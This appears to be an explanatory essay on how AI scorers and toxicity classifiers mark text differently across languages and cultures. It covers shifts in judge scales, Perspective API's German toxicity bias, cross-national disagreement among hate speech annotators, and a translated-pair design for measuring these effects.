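Developers commonly check a scorer by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. A scorer can pass this check in every language and still use a different scale in each. In the invented scores below, the scorer adds half a mark to every answer in Hindi.

| Text | Score in English | Score in Hindi |
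|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| C | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| D (worst) | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Four texts make six pairs, and the scorer orders all six correctly in both languages. The extra half mark disappears from every comparison within a language:

(score of A + shift) − (score of B + shift) = score of A − score of B

The difference between the languages remains when the developer applies a cut-off. A cut-off of 3 or above keeps documents A and B in English, and A, B and C in Hindi.

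To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues set a cut-off near the middle of each scorer's marks and applied it to every language. For the reward models, the share of answers above the cut-off differed between languages by 20 percentage points on reasoning questions and by 43 points on the harder chat questions. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA scored 23% of the English safety answers above the cut-off and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One safety question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

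The abstract reports pairwise accuracy above 90%, which overstates the full results, where averages range from 80% to 91% depending on the scorer. The argument holds without near-perfect ordering, because a check that compares texts only within a language cannot detect a uniform shift in that language's scores, however accurate it is.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) also found this contrast between ranking and marking, using 90,000 human evaluations in ten Indian languages. Models agreed with people fairly well when both compared two answers, but less well when both marked answers one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia.

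Real shifts are also less uniform than the half mark in the table. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average from the reward scores, the scores were still more spread out in English (a standard deviation of 5.92) than in Persian (4.69). In survey researchers' terms, the loading may differ as well as the intercept. About 19% of the remaining variation came from particular answers scoring higher or lower in particular languages. Translation could explain some of this, because a clumsy or improved translation of a single answer would have the same effect.

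### Do scorers mark up what they find unfamiliar?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the scorers apply a looser standard when they are less certain what good text in a language looks like. They measured uncertainty mainly by how badly a model predicts the answer, token by token:

total surprise = − sum over all tokens of log(probability of the token, given the question and the tokens before it)

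They then treated a score as a sum of parts:

score = what the content deserves + β × total surprise + baseline for the language + error

If surprise were the whole explanation, the baselines would all be equal once the equation allowed for it.

Languages with higher total surprise got higher reward scores. Across the 23 languages, the rank correlation was 0.81 with the four reward models pooled, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each model separately. Zhou and colleagues used the total rather than the average per token because tokenizers split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. But for one Llama-based model, the total measured little more than the number of tokens. It was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, while the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Those averages are also suspiciously high, since a model guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens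 would average about 12 with natural logarithms, or 17 in base 2.

Another measure also supports the link. For two of the prompted models, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. Both models gave higher scores in languages where their judgments varied more, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 across languages. The correlations were much weaker across individual answers, at 0.19 and 0.24.

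Adding language to surprise as a predictor improved the prediction of scores in almost every combination of reward model and question type. For Skywork-LLaMA on the harder chat questions, surprise alone accounted for 1.4% of the variation in scores and language alone for 16.5%. For a Qwen-based model on reasoning questions, surprise alone accounted for 21.9% and language alone for 0.7%.

Comparisons within a single language fit the theory less well. If uncertainty raises scores, more surprising answers in Hindi should outscore less surprising ones in Hindi. On the harder chat questions, one reward model scored more surprising answers higher in all 23 languages, and another scored them lower in all 23. Longer answers have higher total surprise, so the models may partly be rewarding or penalizing length. The safest reading is that scorers tend to give higher scores in languages where they are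 less certain, though nobody has yet shown why.

### German tweets and the Perspective API

Among scorers in actual use, the best-documented shift between languages is in toxicity scores. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely readers are to find it toxic. Toxic here roughly means rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Large publishers have used the service to moderate comments, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers in which researchers used it to filter training text for language models.

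In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored a sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries for toxicity. The median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the English translations.

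Machine translation might have softened the insults. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites a finding that translation from Brazilian Portuguese into English can lower toxicity scores, particularly for very toxic comments. Nogara and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they translated Italian tweets into English, and the scores hardly changed, whereas in a random sample of 10,000 German tweets the typical original scored 0.085 higher than its translation. Second, they translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and they report similar results but don't give the figures. The second check is more convincing because both versions are translations, so the German text can't score higher just because it is the original.

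The effect on moderation depends on the cut-off. At 0.7, the value Perspective recommended, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all cut-offs, the median increase was about 430%, which Nogara and colleagues summarise as four times more tweets, although it is over five times as many. The ratios are large partly because few of the English versions reach a high cut-off.

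The cause is unknown, but it looks like a technical fault. The ten most common exact values made up more than 10% of the German scores, while scores in other languages had no such spikes. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the spikes. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages, which makes it less likely that the problem is confined to angry tweets. Nogara and colleagues also report that the excess over the English score was larger for tweets with higher German scores, with a correlation of 0.9, but this is weak evidence. When most English scores are close to zero, the excess nearly equals the German score, so the two will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

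Perspective was far too severe on German, but it can also be far too lenient. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

As of early December 2026 the service still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw has sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, so the German bias may have changed since. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, which researchers can still study after it closes.

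To allow for such shifts, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measures the average score its toxicity classifier for translations gives to professionally written harmless sentences in each language, and treats that average as the language's zero point. This would expose a scorer that finds toxicity in harmless German, but not one that misses insults in Hindi, because the harmless sentences contain no insults.

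### Agreement on individual texts

An average score can stay the same while the scores of individual texts change. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested for this with five models and 25 languages. Their five tasks included reading questions, mathematics and summaries, and no task covered every language. They kept the prompt in English and gave the models only correct reference answers to judge, so every verdict should have been "correct" and every grade 5.

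They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the values in the full results average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use. The models agreed with their own English verdicts more often in Spanish and German than in languages with less text. For one model grading mathematics, agreement between Telugu and English was only 0.002.

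These kappa values make the disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers in English and an unrelated 3% in Hindi. Its verdicts in the two languages match 94% of the time, yet kappa is 0, because two raters who say "correct" that often would match 94% of the time by chance. GPT-3.5 shows this effect on the reading questions, where it accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Fleiss' kappa also counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 5.

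Low kappa is therefore good evidence that a scorer makes mistakes on different texts in different languages. It gives little information about how far the average score moves, and none about the direction.

### Two languages side by side

A different test puts texts in two languages next to each other and asks the model to pick one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?* (a different Zhou), did this with seven models and 15 languages. They used 11,478 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other in another language, and the model had to choose between them, with no ties and an explicit instruction to ignore the language. The researchers measured the preference like this:

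preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language

A model that ignored language would score about zero even if it knew few of the answers. Most of the models favoured English answers when the question was in English, but they disagreed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, nearly always favoured the other language.

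Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models only preferred whichever text was easier for them to predict. For M-Prometheus, less predictable answers were somewhat less likely to win, with a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4. When the other team had answers marked alone, less predictable languages got higher scores, but the two teams measured predictability differently. Both found that language had an effect separate from predictability, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues found it was largest for languages with little text, such as Yoruba.

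In a separate test with both answers in the same language, accuracy in other languages fell further below accuracy in English in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. Scoring values is closer to the humanities and social sciences. But some of that drop may come from models' weaker factual recall in other languages, which would matter less for a scorer that only has to read a page.

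Not every model prefers English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four models an English answer and its Chinese translation, with the option to call a tie. The models called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they did choose, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Even without a preference for English, their judgments still depended on the language. When Yin gave them two different answers to compare and translated the whole comparison into Chinese, they changed 11% to 14% of their decisions, and their accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

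### Which direction should a developer expect?

The results point in several directions at first sight.

| Study | What was at stake | How the model judged | Which language came out higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Quality | One text at a time | Hindi, Greek and Persian above English, French and Italian |
| Nogara and colleagues | Toxicity | One text at a time | German above English |
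| Insult test cited by Hartmann and colleagues | Toxicity | One text at a time | English above Hindi |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | Correctness | Two texts, no ties | Usually English |
| Yin | Quality | Two texts, ties allowed | Mostly ties, otherwise Chinese |

Part of the conflict arises because a high quality score counts in a text's favour, while a high toxicity score counts against it. The quality scorers gave Hindi higher scores and Perspective gave the Hindi insult a lower one, so both results favour Hindi. German is the exception. It has plenty of text online, and the prompted models of Zhou and colleagues gave it the same average as English, so Perspective's higher toxicity scores for German look peculiar to that service.

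The way of judging accounts for more of it. A model that marks a Hindi text alone may use a looser standard than it does for English. When it compares that text with an English one, it may favour the more familiar of the two. Aya Expanse gave Hindi answers higher marks than English ones on all four types of question in the first study, and it nearly always favoured English in the side-by-side study when the question was in the other language. The two studies used different texts, but their results are compatible, since a scorer can mark Hindi generously and still pick English when it has to choose.

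The quality of the texts may also matter. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite Fu and Liu, among others, as evidence that models give lower marks to languages with less text, the reverse of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so a scorer's errors could only lower the marks, whereas Zhou, Resck and colleagues used only the worse answers, which leave more room for errors upwards. A scorer that struggles to tell good from bad in a language might score both closer to the middle, and each team would then see only half of the effect. This can't be the full explanation, because on ordinary chat questions the Hindi average of 4.14 was further from the middle of the scale than the English average of 3.72. A test with equal numbers of good and bad texts would help settle the question.

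None of these studies scored the values in web documents. The closest check is in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), which had a model judge other models' answers about human rights on the same five-point rubric, once in the original language and once in English translation. The spread of scores was much the same either way for languages with a fair amount of available text, and differed slightly for Zulu. This is mildly reassuring, but the texts were short answers from language models, and a similar spread can hide changes in individual scores.

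When a value rubric rewards kindness and penalises cruelty, a scorer that reads a language poorly could also push the total up or down, depending on what the pages contain. Quality scores mostly avoid this problem. A scorer that misses an insult in Hindi underestimates toxicity and makes the text look better than it is, while one that misses an act of kindness underestimates benevolence and makes the text look worse.

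Nor can a developer borrow a correction from the published averages. In the experiment of Zhou, Resck and colleagues, the four prompted models gave the following average marks to the same safety answers:

| Scorer | English | Indonesian | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.41 | 3.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.26 | 2.37 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| M-Prometheus | 2.43 | 1.79 | 2.57 | 1.67 |
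| Llama 3.1 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.84 |

Each average comes from only about 100 answers, so the smaller differences could be chance. Averaged over the four models, the Indonesian and English scores are almost equal, at 2.56 and 2.59, but Aya Expanse scored the Indonesian answers about a quarter of a mark higher than the English ones, and M-Prometheus scored them nearly two thirds of a mark lower. Even the direction of the shift can't be assumed, so the developer whose Indonesian pages averaged half a mark below the English ones has to measure it for the scorer, rubric and pair of languages in use.

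## How can an English rubric impose one culture's values?

A scorer can apply one country's norms identically in every language. Its marks may therefore still follow those norms after the developer has measured the shift and corrected it so that every page gets the same mark in Indonesian as in English.

In the Indonesian example, suppose 80% of the English pages and 55% of the Indonesian pages praise independence from one's parents, and the rest praise obedience. Suppose also that two scorers read both languages perfectly but apply opposite norms.

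| Norm the scorer applies | Mark for an independence page | Mark for an obedience page | English average | Indonesian average | Change when a page is translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence is better | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Obedience is better | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0 |

Both scorers are perfectly invariant. A translation test subtracts the score of a translation from the score of the original, and the norm drops out:

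score of page − score of its translation = norm's mark for the content − norm's mark for the same content = 0

This is true of any norm. A developer who ran only the translation test couldn't tell the two scorers apart, although one scores the English pages half a mark higher and the other scores the Indonesian pages half a mark higher. Passing the test is evidence against scorer language bias, but it doesn't show that the scorer is culturally neutral.

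A developer who wants a fixed-standard verdict will not object to applying one standard everywhere. The problem arises when that standard came from the rubric's wording or the model's training without anyone choosing it.

Newer models respond to moral dilemmas more consistently across languages, but that doesn't solve this problem. As Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a model with a Western bias then has the same bias in every language. Han and Agrawal (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, found that training a model to treat languages more alike helped it carry facts from one language to another, but made its answers less suited to the culture of the person asking, in all six languages they studied. That loss wouldn't harm a descriptive score, but it could ruin a verdict based on local standards.

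Reading a language well and knowing its speakers' culture can also be separate skills, as *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes. A model may lack both. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports moral judgments that changed with the language but didn't consistently match native speakers' values.

### Where the norms come in

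Norms enter as soon as the developer decides what to score. A rubric that scores harm, consent and fairness but not loyalty gives no credit to a page about a man who sacrifices his savings to help his brother. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to compare moral outlooks, covers six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. In the survey data that Haslett and colleagues used, Americans rated care above the other five, while Chinese respondents gave care only average ratings and rated loyalty highly. A rubric mostly about harm therefore weights values roughly as the American respondents did, even if nobody would object to any single line in it.

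Definitions also bring in cultural norms. The United Nations defines hate speech partly by "pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person's identity, and what counts as pejorative depends on where the reader lives. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns that filters on training data can misjudge local idioms, dialect, and slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed.

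Vague words leave even more to the scorer. Consider this invented line from a rubric with marks from 0 (worst) to 5 (best):

> Give a high mark to text that shows respectful, healthy family relationships, and a low mark to text that shows harmful or controlling ones.

The scorer applies it to a blog post by a 24-year-old man. He had a job offer in another city, but his father asked him to stay and help run the family's shop. He wanted the job but stayed, and he writes that he did the right thing.

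A scorer applying the norm that adults choose their own careers reads the father's request as controlling and gives the post a 2. A scorer applying the norm that grown children owe their parents help reads the son's decision as respectful and gives the post a 4. Both have understood the post and followed the rubric. Each would also give a translation the same score as the original, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

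The developer could rewrite the line so that it describes the text and leaves the judging out:

> Look for a disagreement between a parent and an adult child about work, marriage or where to live. Give 1 if the text presents the child's own choice as right, 2 if it takes no side, and 3 if it presents giving way to the parent as right. If there is no such disagreement, write "none".

Both scorers should now give the post a 3. The developer still has to decide whether a 3 is desirable in a training document, but can now make that decision openly instead of leaving it hidden in the scorer's judgment.

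Rewriting helps less when readers disagree about what a text teaches. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) uses the example of Aesop's fable about an ant who works all summer and refuses to feed the idle grasshopper. One reader may think the lesson is that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share it. The rewritten line avoids some of this problem by asking about one specific disagreement, but a scorer must still interpret "presents as right".

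Scorers also differ in where they draw the line between adjacent marks. Wu and Piper had two models check 588 lessons that people had drawn from stories for the ten values in an earlier version of Schwartz's list. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the lessons, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in only 4.8%. Yet the two models ranked the values similarly by how common they were, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They seem to have applied similar definitions of the values but required different amounts of evidence. A developer who keeps only pages that express at least one value would keep far more with Gemini than with GPT-4o.

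Example documents can move that line. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested models on hateful memes from six language communities, with and without examples, one per label, picked by native speakers. With English instructions, examples raised the average detection score of a small model, InstructBLIP, from 0.31 to 0.58. The average for Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, but its score rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on German memes and fell from 0.68 to 0.58 on Italian ones. InstructBLIP may just have learned how to do the task, so its gain is weak evidence about culture. Gemini's mixed results are more worrying, because even examples chosen by native speakers can make scoring worse. A developer who takes every example from English pages has even less reason to expect a model to draw the line correctly in other languages.

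Finally, someone has to check the scorer's marks against human judgments. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 39% of them in English. Most of the English-language posters they could locate were in the United States or Britain, and the English datasets generally didn't record where the annotators came from. If a scorer agrees well with such a dataset, the developer can't tell whose judgments it matches.

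Checking with another model has the same weakness. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, compared eight open models as annotators of online hate in Singapore, and agreement between them reached a kappa of only about 0.42. The share of posts labeled hateful varied so much between models that Ferrara treated comparisons within the data as the main result.

### People judge the same content differently

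The best direct evidence that people in different countries judge the same content differently comes from studies of hate speech, in which researchers have shown identical or translated posts to raters in several places. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) took 300 memes from a mainly English-language website, machine-translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five people in each of five national groups then labelled every meme as hateful or not, and the majority decided the group's label. Everyone got the same United Nations definition of hate speech in their own language.

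| Raters from | Memes labelled hateful | Agreement among raters from that country (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 0.47 |
| Mexico | 55% | 0.39 |
| Germany | 59% | 0.45 |
| India | 60% | 0.40 |
| China | 63% | 0.43 |

The national groups differed over which memes were hateful as well as how many. The American and Indian groups disagreed on 33% of the memes. If they had ranked the memes identically and only drawn the line at different points, they would have disagreed on 9%, the difference between 60% and 51%. Some of the disagreement is noise, since two panels that Bui and colleagues picked at random from all the raters disagreed on 21%.

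Background knowledge explains some of the differences. One meme was about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year, and only the German group labelled it hateful. The city had hundreds of reported sexual offences on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute over refugees. Raters elsewhere may have shared the Germans' norms but missed the reference.

Translation could also explain some of the disagreements, because each group read a different version. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between the two countries. Language errors made up 5.2% of the reasons, while social norms and sensitivity about minority groups made up 53.6%. These figures are useful, but people asked why two countries disagree will naturally look for cultural reasons.

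An earlier experiment, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), avoids the translation problem by keeping everything in English. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 social media posts. Five people each from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post, again with a shared definition. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

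Raters from countries with more distant cultural norms, by a standard index, tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs of countries. But the researchers recruited raters from the United States, Singapore and the other countries through three online platforms, so some of the difference may come from who uses each platform. When two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, the most common sources of disagreement were sarcasm and raters' own views on divisive topics.

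### Whose judgments do models match?

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already asking whether multilingual models impose English-speaking norms. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) compared a multilingual model with separate models for English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They scored actions from bad to good using each model's internal representation of questions such as whether one should do them. If the multilingual model was imposing English norms, its scores in other languages should have been closer to its English scores than the separate models' scores were to each other.

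| Language | Correlation with English, separate models | Correlation with English, multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Czech | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.86 |

German and Chinese moved towards English, but Czech and Arabic did not, so this is weak evidence of English influence. The remaining differences between languages didn't reliably match differences between people.

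Tests of chatbots from 2023 and 2024 gave a clearer result. On the CREHate posts, GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. On posts where all of a country's raters agreed, the figures were 95% for the United States and 87% for Singapore, so noisier Singaporean labels don't explain the gap. When asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, GPT-4 matched the Singaporean labels slightly less often, at 73.3%.

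Bui and colleagues tested five models on their memes, varying the language and whether the model received the caption separately. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model matched American labels best. GPT-4o agreed with the American labels on 75.8% of the English memes and with the Indian labels on 63.1%. With the memes in Hindi, it still agreed more often with the American labels (69.7%) than with the Indian ones (65.4%). Translating the instructions into the local language made no meaningful difference.

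A match with American labels doesn't prove that a model reflects American norms. The Americans labelled the fewest memes hateful, so any lenient model would tend to match them. A model that labelled every meme harmless would match 49% of the American labels and 37% of the Chinese ones.

Newer models gave more reason for caution. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, had answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. For instance, convenience store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh prepared meals to many people in China.

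This time the models were closer to the Chinese raters, with an average error of 1.03 marks against the Chinese ratings and 1.37 against the American ones. The difference came from the Chinese images, to which Americans often gave low marks. The models almost never gave a 1 or a 2, so their marks were closer to those of the more generous group, which for these images was the Chinese raters. Telling the models to answer as Americans reduced the lean toward the Chinese ratings but didn't remove it. Changing the language of the prompt made hardly any difference.

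The models' scores seem to reflect a tendency to avoid low marks more than a preference for either culture. On average, the American raters scored American images 2.2 marks higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored American images 0.85 lower. The models scored the two sets almost alike, with American images only 0.16 higher. However, these are judgments of taste in pictures, and a model may behave differently when it scores the moral content of documents.

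Haslett and colleagues surveyed the moral opinions of ten American models and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about which actions are justifiable. On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, telling the model it was Chinese, and using a Chinese company's model each reduced the difference only slightly.

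Leniency can't explain all of this. Compared with Chinese respondents, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, but corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without entitlement as less justifiable. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found something similar on a wider scale, with models representing most moral topics as less disputed between countries, and more acceptable, than surveys show. Multilingual models were not clearly better.

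The evidence that models lean American is therefore good when they answer surveys and less certain when they score content. Wang and colleagues also conclude that recent models converge on Western safety norms, but much of their evidence is that models were less accurate on memes with translated captions, which could be because translation lost some of the meaning. None of these studies tested a value rubric on web documents. A developer who wants to know whose norms a scorer applies will have to compare its scores with those of raters from several countries and report each comparison separately, as Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend.

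### How local is a local norm?

A local-standard verdict assumes that a community has a norm to apply. The agreement figures in the meme table limit how far that assumption can go. They are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If about half of all labels are "hateful", two people labelling at random would disagree half the time. An alpha of 0.47 then means that two Americans picked at random disagreed on roughly 27% of the memes. Two Mexicans, with an alpha of 0.39, disagreed on about 30%. In the CREHate data, alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. A common rule of thumb is that labels need an alpha of at least 0.667 to support even tentative conclusions, and all ten national figures are well below that. These figures are similar to those in earlier hate speech research, so the raters weren't unusually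 careless, and people in the same country disagree a lot about hate speech.

Majorities from two different countries disagreed only a little more often than the randomly mixed panels did. On average, they disagreed on 26% of the memes, compared with 21% for the mixed panels, and on 21% of the CREHate posts, compared with 19%. The true effect of country is probably larger than these differences of five and two points, because the mixed panels already contain some cultural disagreement. Some pairs of countries, such as the United States and India, also differ much more than the average.

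Studies of other kinds of judgment found similar results. Wu and Piper compared the lessons that people drew from the same story. The average similarity between two people writing in different languages was 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's answers.

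Some subjects do have firm local norms. In the image study, alpha was 0.86 among the American raters and 0.74 among the Chinese raters, but the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12. However, the researchers had looked for questions on which the two cultures might differ, and ten people is a small sample.

A rater's country is also only one influence on their judgments. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) argues that no single cultural factor explains who finds a post hateful. A Christian man in the United States may object to a post because of his nationality, his religion or the combination of the two. To help separate such influences, *D3CODE* (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive comments were and answer a questionnaire about their moral concerns.

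With this much disagreement, a majority label leaves out a lot, because a meme is labelled hateful "in India" whether the vote was three to two or five to none. A score that predicts the share of Indian readers who would object is more accurate than one that gives a single verdict for India.

### Should some standards be common to all?

A universalist would reply that a norm can be right no matter who holds it. If the developer believes that adults should not hit children, matching the more permissive Chinese average on corporal punishment would make the scorer worse.

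But this defends only the norms the developer is willing to state. A scorer with an American outlook may also apply American views on casual sex or family duty. Haslett and colleagues make a related point about "harmlessness", which sounds uncontroversial but becomes contentious when someone has to define harm.

Local majorities can be wrong, as when they accept forced marriage, and they may leave out the people a text attacks. Countries agreed least on the memes about transgender people. Agreement on these averaged 61%, and between the United States and China it was 42%, below the 50% expected if both had labeled at random. These figures come from one topic with three background images, so the exact percentages mean little. But each country's label came from a vote of about five people, and nothing guaranteed that any of them was transgender.

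One alternative is to ask the people concerned. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate comments for toxicity and for prejudice against disabled people. Such raters can recognise harm that a general panel would miss, though they may disagree among themselves. A developer also still has to decide how much weight to give their judgment relative to everyone else's.

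## What can translated pairs show?

A translated pair is a document and its translation, which the scorer marks separately with the same rubric. In a two-way design, a developer comparing English and Hindi pages translates each set into the other language and scores all four sets. This is much better than making pairs from the English pages alone.

### Four averages

In an invented example, a developer draws one random sample of pages written in English and another of pages written in Hindi, translates each sample into the other language, and scores every original and translation from 0 to 5. The test has to use the same scorer that will score the corpus. If that scorer is a small classifier trained on a large model's scores, testing the large model isn't enough, because the classifier may handle Hindi less well.

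| | Scored in English | Scored in Hindi | Language effect (Hindi minus English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Hindi originals | 2.9 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| Content difference (Hindi originals minus English originals) | −0.5 | −0.3 | |

When both sets of pages are scored in the same language, whether English or Hindi, the pages originally written in Hindi score lower. Without any translations, the developer would have only the 3.4 for the English pages and the 3.6 for the Hindi pages, and the Hindi pages would appear to express slightly better values.

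To see how the gap breaks down, write H(hi) for the average mark of the Hindi originals in Hindi and H(en) for the average mark of the same pages in English translation. E(en) and E(hi) are the averages for the English originals in English and in Hindi translation. The score gap is H(hi) − E(en), which compares different pages in different languages. Subtracting H(en) and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but splits it into two parts:

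H(hi) − E(en) = [H(hi) − H(en)] + [H(en) − E(en)]

0.2 = 0.7 + (−0.5)

The 0.7 is the language effect on the Hindi originals, since only the language of the pages changes. The −0.5 is the content difference between different pages, all scored in English.

The developer can also split the gap by way of the English pages in Hindi translation:

H(hi) − E(en) = [E(hi) − E(en)] + [H(hi) − E(hi)]

0.2 = 0.5 + (−0.3)

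Here the language effect is 0.5, measured on the English originals, and the content difference is −0.3, measured in Hindi. Both equations hold exactly for any four averages, and neither is always the right one to use. A developer who wants to know how much the marks of the corpus's Hindi pages would change if the pages were translated into English should use the 0.7, because it was measured on those pages.

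The language effect is not quite the same thing as scorer language bias. It also includes anything the translation did to the marks.

### Why do the two orders disagree?

The language effect is 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, a disagreement of 0.2. The two content differences, −0.3 and −0.5, also differ by 0.2, and this is the same disagreement:

[H(hi) − H(en)] − [E(hi) − E(en)] = [H(hi) − E(hi)] − [H(en) − E(en)] = 0.2

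It equals the score gap only by coincidence in this example. Statisticians call it an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the language depends on which pages are translated. Subtracting one constant from every Hindi score therefore can't correct both samples.

A compressed scale could produce it. Suppose the scorer uses a narrower range of marks in Hindi, following this rule:

Hindi mark = 1.86 + 0.6 × English mark

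An English average of 3.4 then becomes 3.9 in Hindi, and one of 2.9 becomes 3.6, as in the table. A page that gets a 2 in English would get about 3.1 in Hindi, but a page that gets a 4.5 would get almost the same mark in both languages. The Hindi originals have the lower English marks, so their marks rise more in Hindi. In the survey researchers' terms, the loading is smaller in Hindi.

The translation could also produce it. Suppose the scorer is too generous to Hindi by 0.6 but takes 0.1 off any text that reads like a translation. The English originals then lose 0.1 in their Hindi versions, and the Hindi originals lose 0.1 in their English versions:

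effect on the English originals = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

effect on the Hindi originals = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

In this case the average of the two effects, 0.6, is exactly right, because the penalty for translation cancels out. Real scorers may favor translations instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that GPT-4o often preferred machine-translated text to human-written text, mostly in languages with little text online. If such a preference were equally strong in both directions of translation, the language effect would be larger on the English originals than on the Hindi ones.

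A third possibility is that the scorer inflates scores especially for certain kinds of Hindi page, such as essays about family life, and the Hindi sample contains more of them.

The individual pairs can help separate these causes, which the four averages can't do. If the Hindi scale is compressed, low-scoring pages will gain more than high-scoring ones within each sample. If the scorer penalises translations, the gain will be much the same for all pages in a sample but will differ between the samples. To check which pattern holds, the developer should group pages by the average of their two marks. Grouping them by the English mark alone would be misleading, because a page whose English mark is too low by chance will usually seem to gain from being in Hindi.

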